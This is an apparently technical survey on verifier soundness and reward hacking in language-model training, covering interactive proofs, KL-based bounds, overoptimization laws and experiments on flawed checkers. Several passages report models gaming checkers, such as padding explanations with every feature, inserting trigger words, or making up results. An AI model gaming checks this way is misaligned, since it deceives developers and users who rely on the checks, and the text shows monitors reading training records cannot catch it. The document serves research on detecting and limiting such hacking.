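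In an argument, convincing evidence for a false claim may exist, as long as no prover in the class can find it. Suppose a checker keeps only a 256-bit cryptographic hash of a large file and later has to decide whether another file is identical to the original. There are far more possible files than hashes, so other files with the same hash must exist. A prover with unlimited computing power would find one and pass every time. For a well-designed hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to do this, and trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The soundness error of this check is 1 against all provers and, as far as anyone knows, practically zero against those that could exist.

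Beaver notes that most results that protect only against adversaries with limited computing power depend on unproven assumptions, for example that factoring large numbers is hard. Protection against unlimited adversaries needs no such assumption, but it may require unreasonable amounts of communication or computation.

When assessing a checker of trained models, it is reasonable to consider only producers with limited computing power, because every training run has a limit. But this helps only if we have some reason to believe that the checker's mistakes are hard to find. Cryptographers design hash functions so that failures are hard to find, and they spend years attacking them before relying on them. The fine-tuned judge that accepted a lone brace in Huang and colleagues' training runs had not been designed or tested in this way.

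### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, combine an interactive proof with a trained model. In their opening example, a student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but the student can't tell from this score whether 42 is right. Their Self-Proving model gives an answer y to the input x and then responds to a series of queries from a verifier V, which accepts or rejects y.

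V is a program that a person has written for one kind of task, and it has to satisfy the full soundness condition. For every input x, every incorrect answer y and every prover, V accepts with probability at most s. The provers include ones that know V's specification and have unlimited computing power. The measure of the model's own success is much weaker. Its verifiability is the probability that V accepts, averaged over inputs from a distribution μ and over the model's answers to them:

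$$\text{ver}=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P_\theta(x)}\,[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after an exchange with } P_\theta],$$

where $P_\theta$ is the trained model. Whenever V accepts, either y is correct or V has made a false acceptance, so the verifiability is at most the probability of a correct answer plus s. If V accepts 90% of the time and s is one in a million, the model is right on at least 89.9999% of inputs. That is hardly better than a benchmark score of 90%, but the student now also learns which answers to rely on.

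In a workshop version of the work, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. The proofs are very short. To show that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, a prover can send 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 53 divides both 212 and 159 and that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. Every common divisor of 212 and 159 divides the left side of this equation, and therefore 53, so none can be larger than 53. No incorrect answer has a proof of this form, so s is 0. Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly without any help, so this work demonstrates the method but is not yet a useful application.

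Amit and colleagues relax only the requirement on the model, because a model that learned from samples cannot be expected to succeed on every input x as the honest prover does. Soundness is a property of V and does not depend on the model, so a person can prove it from V's specification before anyone has trained a model.

If the model cannot prove an answer, the user knows that something is wrong and can ask again or look for a better model, but if V accepts an incorrect answer, the user relies on it. Anyone can estimate verifiability by running the model on a few thousand inputs from μ, but testing a sample of provers cannot establish soundness against all of them.

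One of the two training methods that Amit and colleagues propose resembles the reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that *Tulu 3* named, and they regard the *Tulu 3* method as an implementation of theirs. The model interacts with V, and the algorithm updates the model only after exchanges that V accepts. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so they suggest training it first on records of accepted exchanges. The training rules are similar, but soundness comes from a theorem about V. The string-matching rules and language-model judges that often supply rewards in practice have no such theorem, so training against them optimizes the model without guaranteeing soundness.

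### What the definition presupposes

The definition begins with L, so someone has to settle exactly which claims are true before anyone can prove a verifier sound. Given an exact L, interactive proofs cover a wide range of problems. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes Adi Shamir's proof that they exist for every problem a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Soundness has no meaning for a claim if nobody can say what would make it true. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the definition to a person questioning a language model, and also excludes statements without a definite truth value.

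Even in the check of C = AB, A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly when the producer made no mistake, because computers usually store fractions in rounded form. The checker therefore has to allow a small tolerance, and a producer can make any change that stays within it. Amit and colleagues give a general definition for such cases. It requires V to reject, with high probability, any answer whose distance from being correct exceeds a stated threshold, but V may accept answers that are wrong by less.

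An exact claim can also be about an average. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) study provers that offer a learned rule and claim that its average error is close to the lowest possible for a given class of rules. The verifier checks this claim with relatively few random examples, and even an unlimited prover should have little chance of passing off a much worse rule. Soundness here covers only the rule's average accuracy, so the rule may still fail on any particular input.

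People can also replace a vague claim with a related, exact one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions "proofs of inference", which certify that a given output came from a given model and input. *VRMaaS* (2026) builds on such tools for services that run reward models, the models that score outputs during training. Such a proof can establish that a score came from the promised reward model, but not that the output deserved the score.

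The definition also assumes that V runs as specified. In the classical theory the verifier carries out every check without error, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a person questioning a language model does not. Programs can also depart from their specification. If Freivalds's check seeds its random-number generator with the time of day, a producer that can guess the time can compute r in advance. The bound of one in a million then no longer applies, because its proof, though still correct, assumes truly random coins.

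A second checker could confirm that the first runs as specified, but then the second would need checking too. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) discusses ending this regress with a verifier that verifies itself, and objects that an error could make such a verifier wrongly confirm its own correctness. Designers of proof assistants instead try to keep the kernel, the part that has to be trusted, small enough for people to inspect.

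## How selection and training make rare errors common

Most checkers that supply rewards have no proof of soundness. At best, their developers have measured how often the checker accepts wrong outputs from some existing producer. Let E be the set of false acceptances, which are pairs of a task and an incorrect output that the checker accepts, and let ε be the probability that a task and the starting producer's output form a pair in E. (In the notation used for average accuracy, ε = (1 − p)f.) Selection and training favour whatever the checker accepts, so the probability of E can grow even if ε is small.

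A small ε alone does not limit that growth. If E contains even one output for each task, a producer can submit that output every time, as the stored table does in the sorting test. A guarantee also needs a number that measures how far the optimized producer has moved from the starting one.

### Two partial guarantees

For best-of-n, the second number is n. The final output is one of the n draws, so it can be in E only if at least one draw is. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most nε. If ε is one in a million, best-of-1,000 produces a false acceptance at most 0.1% of the time, even if the checker ranks every false acceptance above every correct output. Like soundness, this bound limits false acceptances but not the hacked share.

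A trained model can move much further from its starting point. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy π from the starting policy π₀:

$$K=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

averaged over tasks. For each output that the trained model makes, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that output has become, and K is the average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that always gives an answer it used to give once in 1,000 attempts has K = ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

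Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a general inequality that also yields a bound for E. For any function g of the output,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]\;\le\;K+\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(g)].$$

Let g be ln(1/ε) on E and 0 everywhere else. The left side is then π(E) · ln(1/ε), where π(E) is the trained model's probability of a false acceptance. On the right, exp(g) equals 1/ε on E, which has probability ε under the starting policy and so contributes exactly 1. The other outputs contribute 1 − ε. The sum is less than 2, and therefore

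$$\pi(E)\;\le\;\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

If ε is one in a million, ln(1/ε) is 13.8. At K = 5 the bound is 41%, and at K = 14 it exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

| ε | Best-of-1,000 | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 25% | 82% | no bound |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 12% | 41% | no bound |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 8% | 27% | 71% |

A better argument could hardly improve these numbers, because a producer that moves 41% of its probability onto E, and otherwise keeps the old proportions, has a K of almost exactly 5. A producer that makes only false acceptances, in their old proportions, has K = 13.8, so no guarantee remains at K = 14. A long answer can reach 14 nats with even a small average change per token. The K of a whole answer is the sum of the contributions of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time,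 so an answer of 500 tokens reaches 14 nats with an average of 0.028 per token.

The table also shows that a better checker lowers the best-of-n bound much more than the KL bound. If ε falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the best-of-n bound becomes a thousand times smaller, but the KL bound falls by only a third.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the KL divergence of best-of-n as K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which puts best-of-1,000 at 5.9 nats from its starting point. At that distance the KL bound would allow 48% false acceptances, while the direct argument allows only 0.1%. The direct limit is lower because best-of-n can make any set of outputs at most n times as likely, whereas a trained model with the same K can make a few outputs a million times as likely.

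Developers often limit K by subtracting a penalty βK from the reward. Moya and colleagues show that exact gradient ascent from the starting policy then keeps K at or below (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance probability. This holds because the reward cannot exceed 1. With β = 0.2, K stays below 5 and the 41% bound applies, but with β = 0.05, K can approach 20. They also give a direct bound on the rise in false acceptances, √(K/2), but it doesn't use ε and reaches 100% at K = 2.

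### What an ideal optimum does to a hard task

Suppose training found the policy with the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty. Aouad and colleagues give the known formula for this optimum, which in the present notation is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

where r is the reward. If r is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, exp(1/β), and then rescales everything to add up to 1. The odds of acceptance rise by that factor. But the ratio between any two accepted outputs stays as it was, and so does the hacked share on each task.

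On a hard task, 0.1% of the starting model's answers might be correct and 0.9% might be false acceptances, with the checker rejecting the rest. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the odds of acceptance rise from 1:99 to more than 200:1. Nearly all answers are then accepted, of which 10% are correct and 90% are wrong. A developer who tested the model on this task with a perfect checker would find that it had become a hundred times as likely to answer correctly. That improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the training checker is sound, because false acceptances also became a hundred times as common.

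The overall hacked share across several tasks can rise even if the share on each task stays the same. This happens if the hard task is combined with an easy one on which half of the answers are initially correct and the checker accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones. At that point, few accepted answers come from the hard task, so less than 2% of all accepted answers are wrong. When the checker accepts every answer on both tasks, 45% are wrong, even though average correctness has risen from 25% to 55%.

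Resampling with a pass-or-fail checker has the same ceiling. If someone draws answers to the hard task until one passes, that answer is correct with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%, however many draws it took. Allowing more draws only reduces the chance that none passes. With a limit of 100 draws, the procedure returns a correct answer 6% of the time, a wrong one 57% of the time and otherwise nothing. With a limit of 500, it returns a correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong one 89% of the time.

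Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, about models that write programs until one passes the unit tests. They used the HumanEval and MBPP programming problems, and ran larger test suites to find wrong programs that had passed the original tests. Models that were less accurate on a single attempt also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Their accuracy levelled off as the number of attempts grew, in some cases below a strong model's accuracy on one attempt. If returning a wrong program does more harm than returning none, the net benefit eventually falls with more attempts, and the best number of attempts could be less than ten.

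A checker that gives scores partly avoids this problem, because someone with more draws can require a higher score. How much this helps depends on the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct outputs that pass against the share of incorrect outputs that pass as the required score changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a later theoretical result that the achievable accuracy depends on the end of this curve where almost no incorrect output passes. One cannot predict the curve's shape there from experiments with few draws, so early gains from resampling are a poor guide to later ones.

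### When the hacked share grows

Real training adjusts parameters that all outputs share rather than jumping to the ideal optimum, so a change that makes one accepted output more likely also affects the others. Moya and colleagues analyse this under strong assumptions: the checker and the mix of tasks stay fixed, the checker never rejects correct work, and training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance probability in continuous time (gradient flow). Actual training takes finite steps based on samples.

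Let p again be the acceptance probability and q the hacked share. Write ṗ and q̇ for their rates of change during training. Correctness, p(1 − q), changes at the rate (1 − q)ṗ − pq̇, so it falls when

$$p\,\dot q\;>\;(1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted outputs are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more outputs. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of outputs (p), 10% of those are hacked (q), and acceptance is rising by 1 percentage point per step. The gain is 0.9 points per step, so correctness falls if the hacked share rises by more than 1.5 points per step. Moya and colleagues prove that this inequality holds at some moment in a run if and only if the run contains a pair of policies that meets Skalse and colleagues' definition, where the later policy earns more reward but is correct less often.

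What moves the hacked share is a matter of directions in the space of the model's parameters. Divide the outputs into correct ones (G), false acceptances (H, for hacks) and rejected ones (N). For each group let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction that makes the group likelier fastest. Moya and colleagues follow z, the logarithm of the ratio of false acceptances to correct outputs, and find that

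$$\dot z=p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{leakage}}+\underbrace{q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

The hacked share grows when the bracket is positive. Hack bias is never negative. It arises because false acceptances contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the outputs that pass, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. Leakage from correct answers to hacks can have either sign. It is positive when the direction that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct outputs. In the sorting task, for example, an update that makes the model better at the three test lists may help the stored table more than it helps a general sorting routine. The hacked share shrinks if leakage is negative and large enough to outweigh the bias.

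Moya and colleagues work out the simplest case, a single task with one output in each group and a separate adjustable parameter for each output. Here the rate reduces to (1 − p) times the difference between the probability of the hack and that of the correct output, so whichever is more common at the start increases its lead. If this model starts at the hard task's 0.1% and 0.9%, only about 0.13% of the answers are correct when acceptance reaches 99%, compared with 10% at the ideal optimum. If the two starting values were swapped, nearly all the answers would end up correct. Moya and colleagues caution that neural networks need not behave this way, but the comparison shows that the 10% depends on an optimum that real training may not reach.

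Their experiments also show that the outcome depends on the share of accepted outputs that are wrong at the start. In a simple one-step decision problem, correctness and reward both improved when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a checker that read only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. The model started from equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the checker accepted. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct. In the one-task model, equal shares would have stayed equal. Here they did not, presumably because copying the hint was much easier to learn than the rules.

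### Why the training record cannot reveal false acceptances

Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of such a run, with every task, output, verdict and parameter, cannot reveal whether the checker has accepted anything wrong. The argument compares two worlds with the same checker, the same starting model and the same random choices. Every output the checker accepts is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. The first outputs are the same in both worlds, so the checker gives the same verdicts, training makes the same update, and the next outputs are the same too. This repeats at every step, so the two records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

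Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't help identify them. In a world with both correct and incorrect accepted outputs, swapping the two labels on every accepted output gives a second world with the same record. Any guess about whether a particular accepted output is correct is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the monitor errs with probability at least one half in at least one of them. The same problem affects any rule that adjusts training based on the record, because an update that makes hacks rarer in one world makes correct outputs rarer in the other. A KL penalty is such a rule, so it can limit how much the hack probability changes but cannot guarantee that it falls.

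These proofs allow any labelling of the accepted outputs, but people can usually rule some out. For instance, the lone braces in Huang and colleagues' training runs were obviously wrong. A monitor that uses such knowledge may work well, but the knowledge must come from outside the record, so logging more verdicts from the same checker adds none. Correctness labels from another source can supply it, and Moya and colleagues design a correction to training that uses these labels.

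Their assumption that the checker never rejects correct work matters less here than for the growth results. If the checker can reject correct work, more labellings fit the record, still including the two worlds used in the proof. The formula for the hacked share still holds among accepted outputs. But total correctness then includes correct outputs that the checker rejects, so it can fall because those outputs become rarer.

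### Graded scores and overoptimization

Many rewards are scores, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. They then train a second model to produce responses that score highly. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as this optimization continues. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

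The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d = √K, and a and b as constants fitted to each setting, the gold score relative to the start followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because K is the square of d, the whole gain is lost at four times the K of the peak, compared with about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

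The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as outputs move away from those the proxy learned from. A proxy might learn from ordinary responses that longer ones are better, for example, and go on rewarding length when it no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to this effect. Noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing outputs by proxy score then favors high noise as well as high quality. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real, but the gold score still rises with the proxy score without limit.

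Larger proxies had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, though fewer than about 2,000 brought little improvement. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same K. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on the K the policy had reached. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger K than best-of-n for the same effect, so Gao and colleagues advise against using K to compare the two methods.

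These curves describe a setting in which a model's judgments are treated as the truth, so they leave out the errors that people make when they judge responses. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

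Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how M, the number of comparisons, affects the result. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. In this model, the gain in true quality is at most proportional to √K or roughly √ln M, whichever is smaller. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached rose in line with √ln M, which only increases from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. The data hardly distinguish √ln M from ln M (for the smallest proxy the fits were 0.992 and 0.990, where 1 is perfect), but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. More data therefore raises the peak very slowly, and the amount of useful optimization a proxy can support grows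 only with the logarithm of M.

### Random errors and errors a producer can learn

For pass-or-fail rewards, some researchers reached a more reassuring conclusion, namely that checker errors merely slow training down. It rests on the noisy channel of Cai and colleagues, with fixed rates f of false acceptance and r of false rejection. If a producer is correct with probability c, the checker accepts its outputs with probability

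$$f+(1-f-r)\,c.$$

If f + r is below 1, this rises with c and depends on nothing else about the producer. The producer can earn more reward only by being correct more often, so reward hacking cannot happen.

Adjusting the rewards can cancel the effect of the checker's errors on average. Cai and colleagues replace each reward R with (R − f)/(1 − f − r), where f is the share of wrong outputs the checker passes and r is the share of right outputs it rejects. If f = 10% and r = 20%, a pass earns 1.29 and a failure earns −0.14. A wrong output then earns 0 on average and a right one earns 1, as with a perfect checker.

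The channel assumes that every wrong output passes with probability f, whoever made it, which would make f the checker's soundness error. This is a strong assumption, because f is measured as an average over one producer's outputs but applied to every output that any producer could make. When errors depend on content, Cai and colleagues' formulas correct only the average rate and leave some bias.

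When errors are random, models can tolerate many of them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the checker's verdicts on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, and in other studies random errors lowered final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random checker errors with systematic ones, which depend on the task and the output. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer exactly, so they could add a chosen error to a perfect checker and follow its effect at every step.

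Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers that contained a certain formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and then learned normally. Systematic false acceptances had more lasting effects. One checker also accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all wrong answers, and progress stalled because the training algorithm weights each answer by how far its reward is from the group's average. When every answer in a group passes, all the weights are zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

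Other checkers accepted any output that contained a particular word. With a perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. It reached only 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". Egashira and colleagues found from the outputs that a model can open with "Certainly" and then do the sum as before. To use the word "python", however, the model began to write program code, which it could not run, and made up the result. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

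False acceptances can quickly become common on hard tasks. In DeepSeek-R1's groups of 16 answers, a passing answer gets a weight of about +3.9 if no other passes, compared with +1.7 if four pass. A single false acceptance is therefore reinforced especially strongly when the model almost never solves the problem correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage in the arithmetic experiments tracked the product of how often the starting model used the trigger word and the average weight the word received. A word that worked only half of the time did no such damage, because correct answers still passed every time, so answering correctly brought more reward than using the word.

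The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse with a checker that at first accepted very few wrong answers. In another comparison, a checker that accepted errors on both sides of the right answer led only to a plateau, while one that accepted them unevenly, and so had a strictly lower error rate, led to collapse. Corrections based on f and r offer little protection against such cases because f changes as the model learns. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against a false acceptance that a model could learn to trigger. One of Cai and colleagues' corrections failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, which is a milder kind of systematic error.

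## Tests, model judges and human raters under optimization

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record cannot reveal false acceptances, so researchers need a separate measure of correctness to see how optimization affects a checker. The cleanest experiments use small artificial tasks where a program can determine whether each output is correct. Studies of real tests, model judges and human raters are closer to practice, but their measure of correctness, like the checker, is usually imperfect.

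### An exact checker and its damaged copies

Arunkumar and colleagues built their task from access rules for AI agents. A gate reads ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and the kind of data involved, and applies an ordered list of rules to allow or block it. Only 124,416 combinations of feature values exist, so a program can compute every decision and find all the minimal sufficient reasons for it. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features whose values settle the decision regardless of the other features, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee.

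A language model sees a request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. The exact checker extracts the features that the explanation cites and computes precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision.

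The researchers then damaged this checker in seven ways. One copy checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. Another checks whether the cited features settle the decision, and a third measures recall, but neither penalizes irrelevant features. A noisy copy randomly flips features between "cited" and "not cited". Of the remaining three, one confuses related features, one uses a rule list with one rule missing, and one uses a Claude Haiku model to extract the citations.

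Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues audited most of these copies on explanations built from templates, so that they knew which features each explanation cited. They measured each copy's selection error, which is the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. They also measured whether it scored explanations above their true reward on average, which they call optimistic, or below it, which they call pessimistic.

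The trained model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. After supervised training on example explanations, it had a true reward of 0.731 on 96 requests to gates it had never seen. It then received 150 steps of reinforcement learning on one checker's scores. Where the table lists two results, they come from two runs.

| Checker used as reward | Selection error | Average score minus true reward | True reward after training |
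|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Related features confused | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% of features flipped | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% flipped | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% flipped | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Right decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
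| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The sufficiency checker has an obvious weakness, because an explanation that cites every feature always determines the decision. Training increased the average number of cited features from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation late in training cited eight features, of which only three mattered, and it scored 1.00 on the checker although its true reward was 0.55. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring only their length would not have revealed the change.

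The checker that scored only the decision failed differently. Almost every explanation already stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. This run showed little hacking because the model learned little.

Small errors that mostly preserved the ranking did little harm. The run with the model judge ended level with the exact checker's average of 0.871, even though the judge scored some explanations wrongly. The judge held up under training here, but this is only one run.

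### What the audit predicted

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average true reward after training on the exact checker minus the true reward after training on the damaged one. Their fitted rule is

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that produced an update. For optimistic checkers β is 1.81, and for pessimistic ones 0.77. In the first sufficiency run u was 0.547, so the rule gives 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.204. It does worse for the checker that looked only at the decision, where it gives 0.07 and the damage was 0.16.

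This is a fit to 13 runs, not yet a prediction. The selection errors in the table come from a second audit, which the researchers ran after those runs had finished, using the kind of gates used in training. The audit before training found selection errors of 0.208 for the sufficiency checker and 0.504 for the decision-only checker, but it did not cover the model judge.

The main test was a replication, in which the researchers rewrote the training program in another software framework and ran eight further configurations, varying the model, the numerical precision and the amount of supervised training. They recorded their predictions beforehand, though they amended two sets after seeing some data. Training on the sufficiency checker did damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them the damage exceeded two standard errors. A recall-only run did more damage, 0.122 with a standard error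 of 0.026, compared with 0.083 for sufficiency in the same setting.

The size of the damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 for the sufficiency checker, against an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers could not explain the difference after testing the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and longer training. Optimistic checkers again did more damage per unit of selection error, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. The audit can thus identify checkers that are likely to be padded or gamed, but it cannot yet predict how much damage will result.

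The prediction that a more capable producer would do more damage did hold. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the damage was at first a negligible 0.017. It rose to 0.087 after more supervised training made the model better at the task. Huang and colleagues had suspected something similar of their judge, whose flaws a weak model failed to find.

These results all come from models with at most 4 billion parameters on one family of tasks. The researchers also tested the trained models on real access policies from public software projects. The model trained on the sufficiency checker still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965, but it had the highest average score of all the versions, though the differences were within the uncertainty. It scored well because citing indiscriminately happened to lower the score only slightly on these policies, which shows that an average can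 hide a hack even when the underlying measure is exact.

### Search against a sound, a frozen and a corrected checker

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, study an even smaller task, in which the producer is a search program. A hidden program takes a whole number and applies four operations chosen from adding 1, subtracting 1, doubling, tripling, negating and squaring. The producer must find a program that behaves the same way. Its true reward is the share of eight input-output pairs that its program reproduces.

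They compared three checkers. The sound one runs the candidate program on the eight pairs. The frozen one is a simple regression that predicts the reward from the program's length, its operations and the pairs of neighbouring operations, without running the program. It was trained on 1,000 random programs with known rewards. The corrected one starts identical to the frozen one, but every 25 steps it runs 25 programs the search has visited and learns from the results.

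At each of 250 steps, the search tried 16 small changes to its current program and moved to the one with the highest score. Averaged over 40 tasks, the true reward ended at 0.869 with the sound checker, 0.178 with the frozen one and 0.297 with the corrected one. The search against the frozen checker got stuck within about 15 steps, on programs that the checker permanently overrated. Corrections stopped the overrating, and the corrected checker ended up scoring the search's programs too low, by 0.101 on average.

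The result of 0.869 shows that a sound checker does not guarantee a successful producer, since this kind of search can get stuck on a program that no small change improves. "Sound" also has a narrow meaning here, because Reddy and Karmakar count a program as correct if it reproduces the eight pairs. Such a program gets full reward even if it differs from the hidden program on a ninth input. If the aim were to recover the hidden program, the eight pairs would have the same weakness as the three lists in the sorting test.

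Best-of-n gave similar results. A program picked at random had a true reward of 0.079. Choosing the best of 2,048 by execution raised this to 0.831. With the learned checker, the true reward peaked at about 512 draws, then fell to 0.104 at 2,048.

Reddy and Karmakar then repeated the study with ten operations, about ten billion possible programs and criteria fixed in advance. Of ten hypotheses, three failed and one held only in part, and one criterion turned out to be statistically invalid. A shallow learned checker levelled off instead of collapsing, with a true reward of 0.191 at 256 draws and 0.184 at 4,096. A stronger one, built from decision trees over 359 program features, kept improving up to 4,096 draws, where it reached 59% of what execution achieved. Learned checkers therefore do not always collapse, at least at this amount of optimization.

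The corrected checker did not beat the frozen one against the same kind of search as in the small study. The true reward was 0.211 with the frozen checker and 0.207 with the corrected one. Reddy and Karmakar traced this to a flaw in the search, which kept comparing new programs with an outdated score after each correction and so stopped moving. With the flaw repaired, the true reward was 0.282 with the corrected checker and 0.211 with the frozen one. The explanation is plausible, but they found it after seeing the result. The corrected checker did beat the frozen one in preregistered tests against two other kinds of search, including one that moved to unchecked programs after every correction.

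### Executed code as the reference

In the same work, Reddy and Karmakar tested language models as judges of real code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs to solve short programming problems, up to 48 for each. Two judges, Haiku itself and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the programs without running them. The researchers measured the true reward by running each problem's unit tests, and they report the true reward of the program the judge chose as a fraction of the best available. On the MBPP problems, the weaker judge's fraction fell from 0.835 with 2 candidates to 0.729 with 32. The stronger judge's fell from 0.855 to 0.821, which could be due to chance.

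These figures exclude problems on which all candidates did equally well, which made up half of MBPP. The tasks were too easy to show what happens when a judge reaches the limit of its ability, but within that limit the better judge was clearly more robust.

In an experiment on deliberately fooling the judges, the model was asked for subtly wrong code but mostly wrote correct code, so the results provide little evidence about deception. Even so, the weaker judge greatly overrated some honest attempts. For the most overrated of 32 honest attempts, its score exceeded the true score by 0.53 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking that attempt requires the true scores, so the result shows which errors are available to an optimizer, not how often best-of-n would choose them.

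Reddy and Karmakar also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, for 400 steps on MBPP. One run used a frozen learned checker. Two runs corrected the same checker every 25 steps on a tenth of the recent programs; one executed those programs, and the other had a language model judge them. The last run executed every program.

| Reward during training | Checker's score at the end | True reward at the end | Highest true reward during training |
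|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen checker | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Corrected by a model's opinion | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Corrected by running programs | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Running every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

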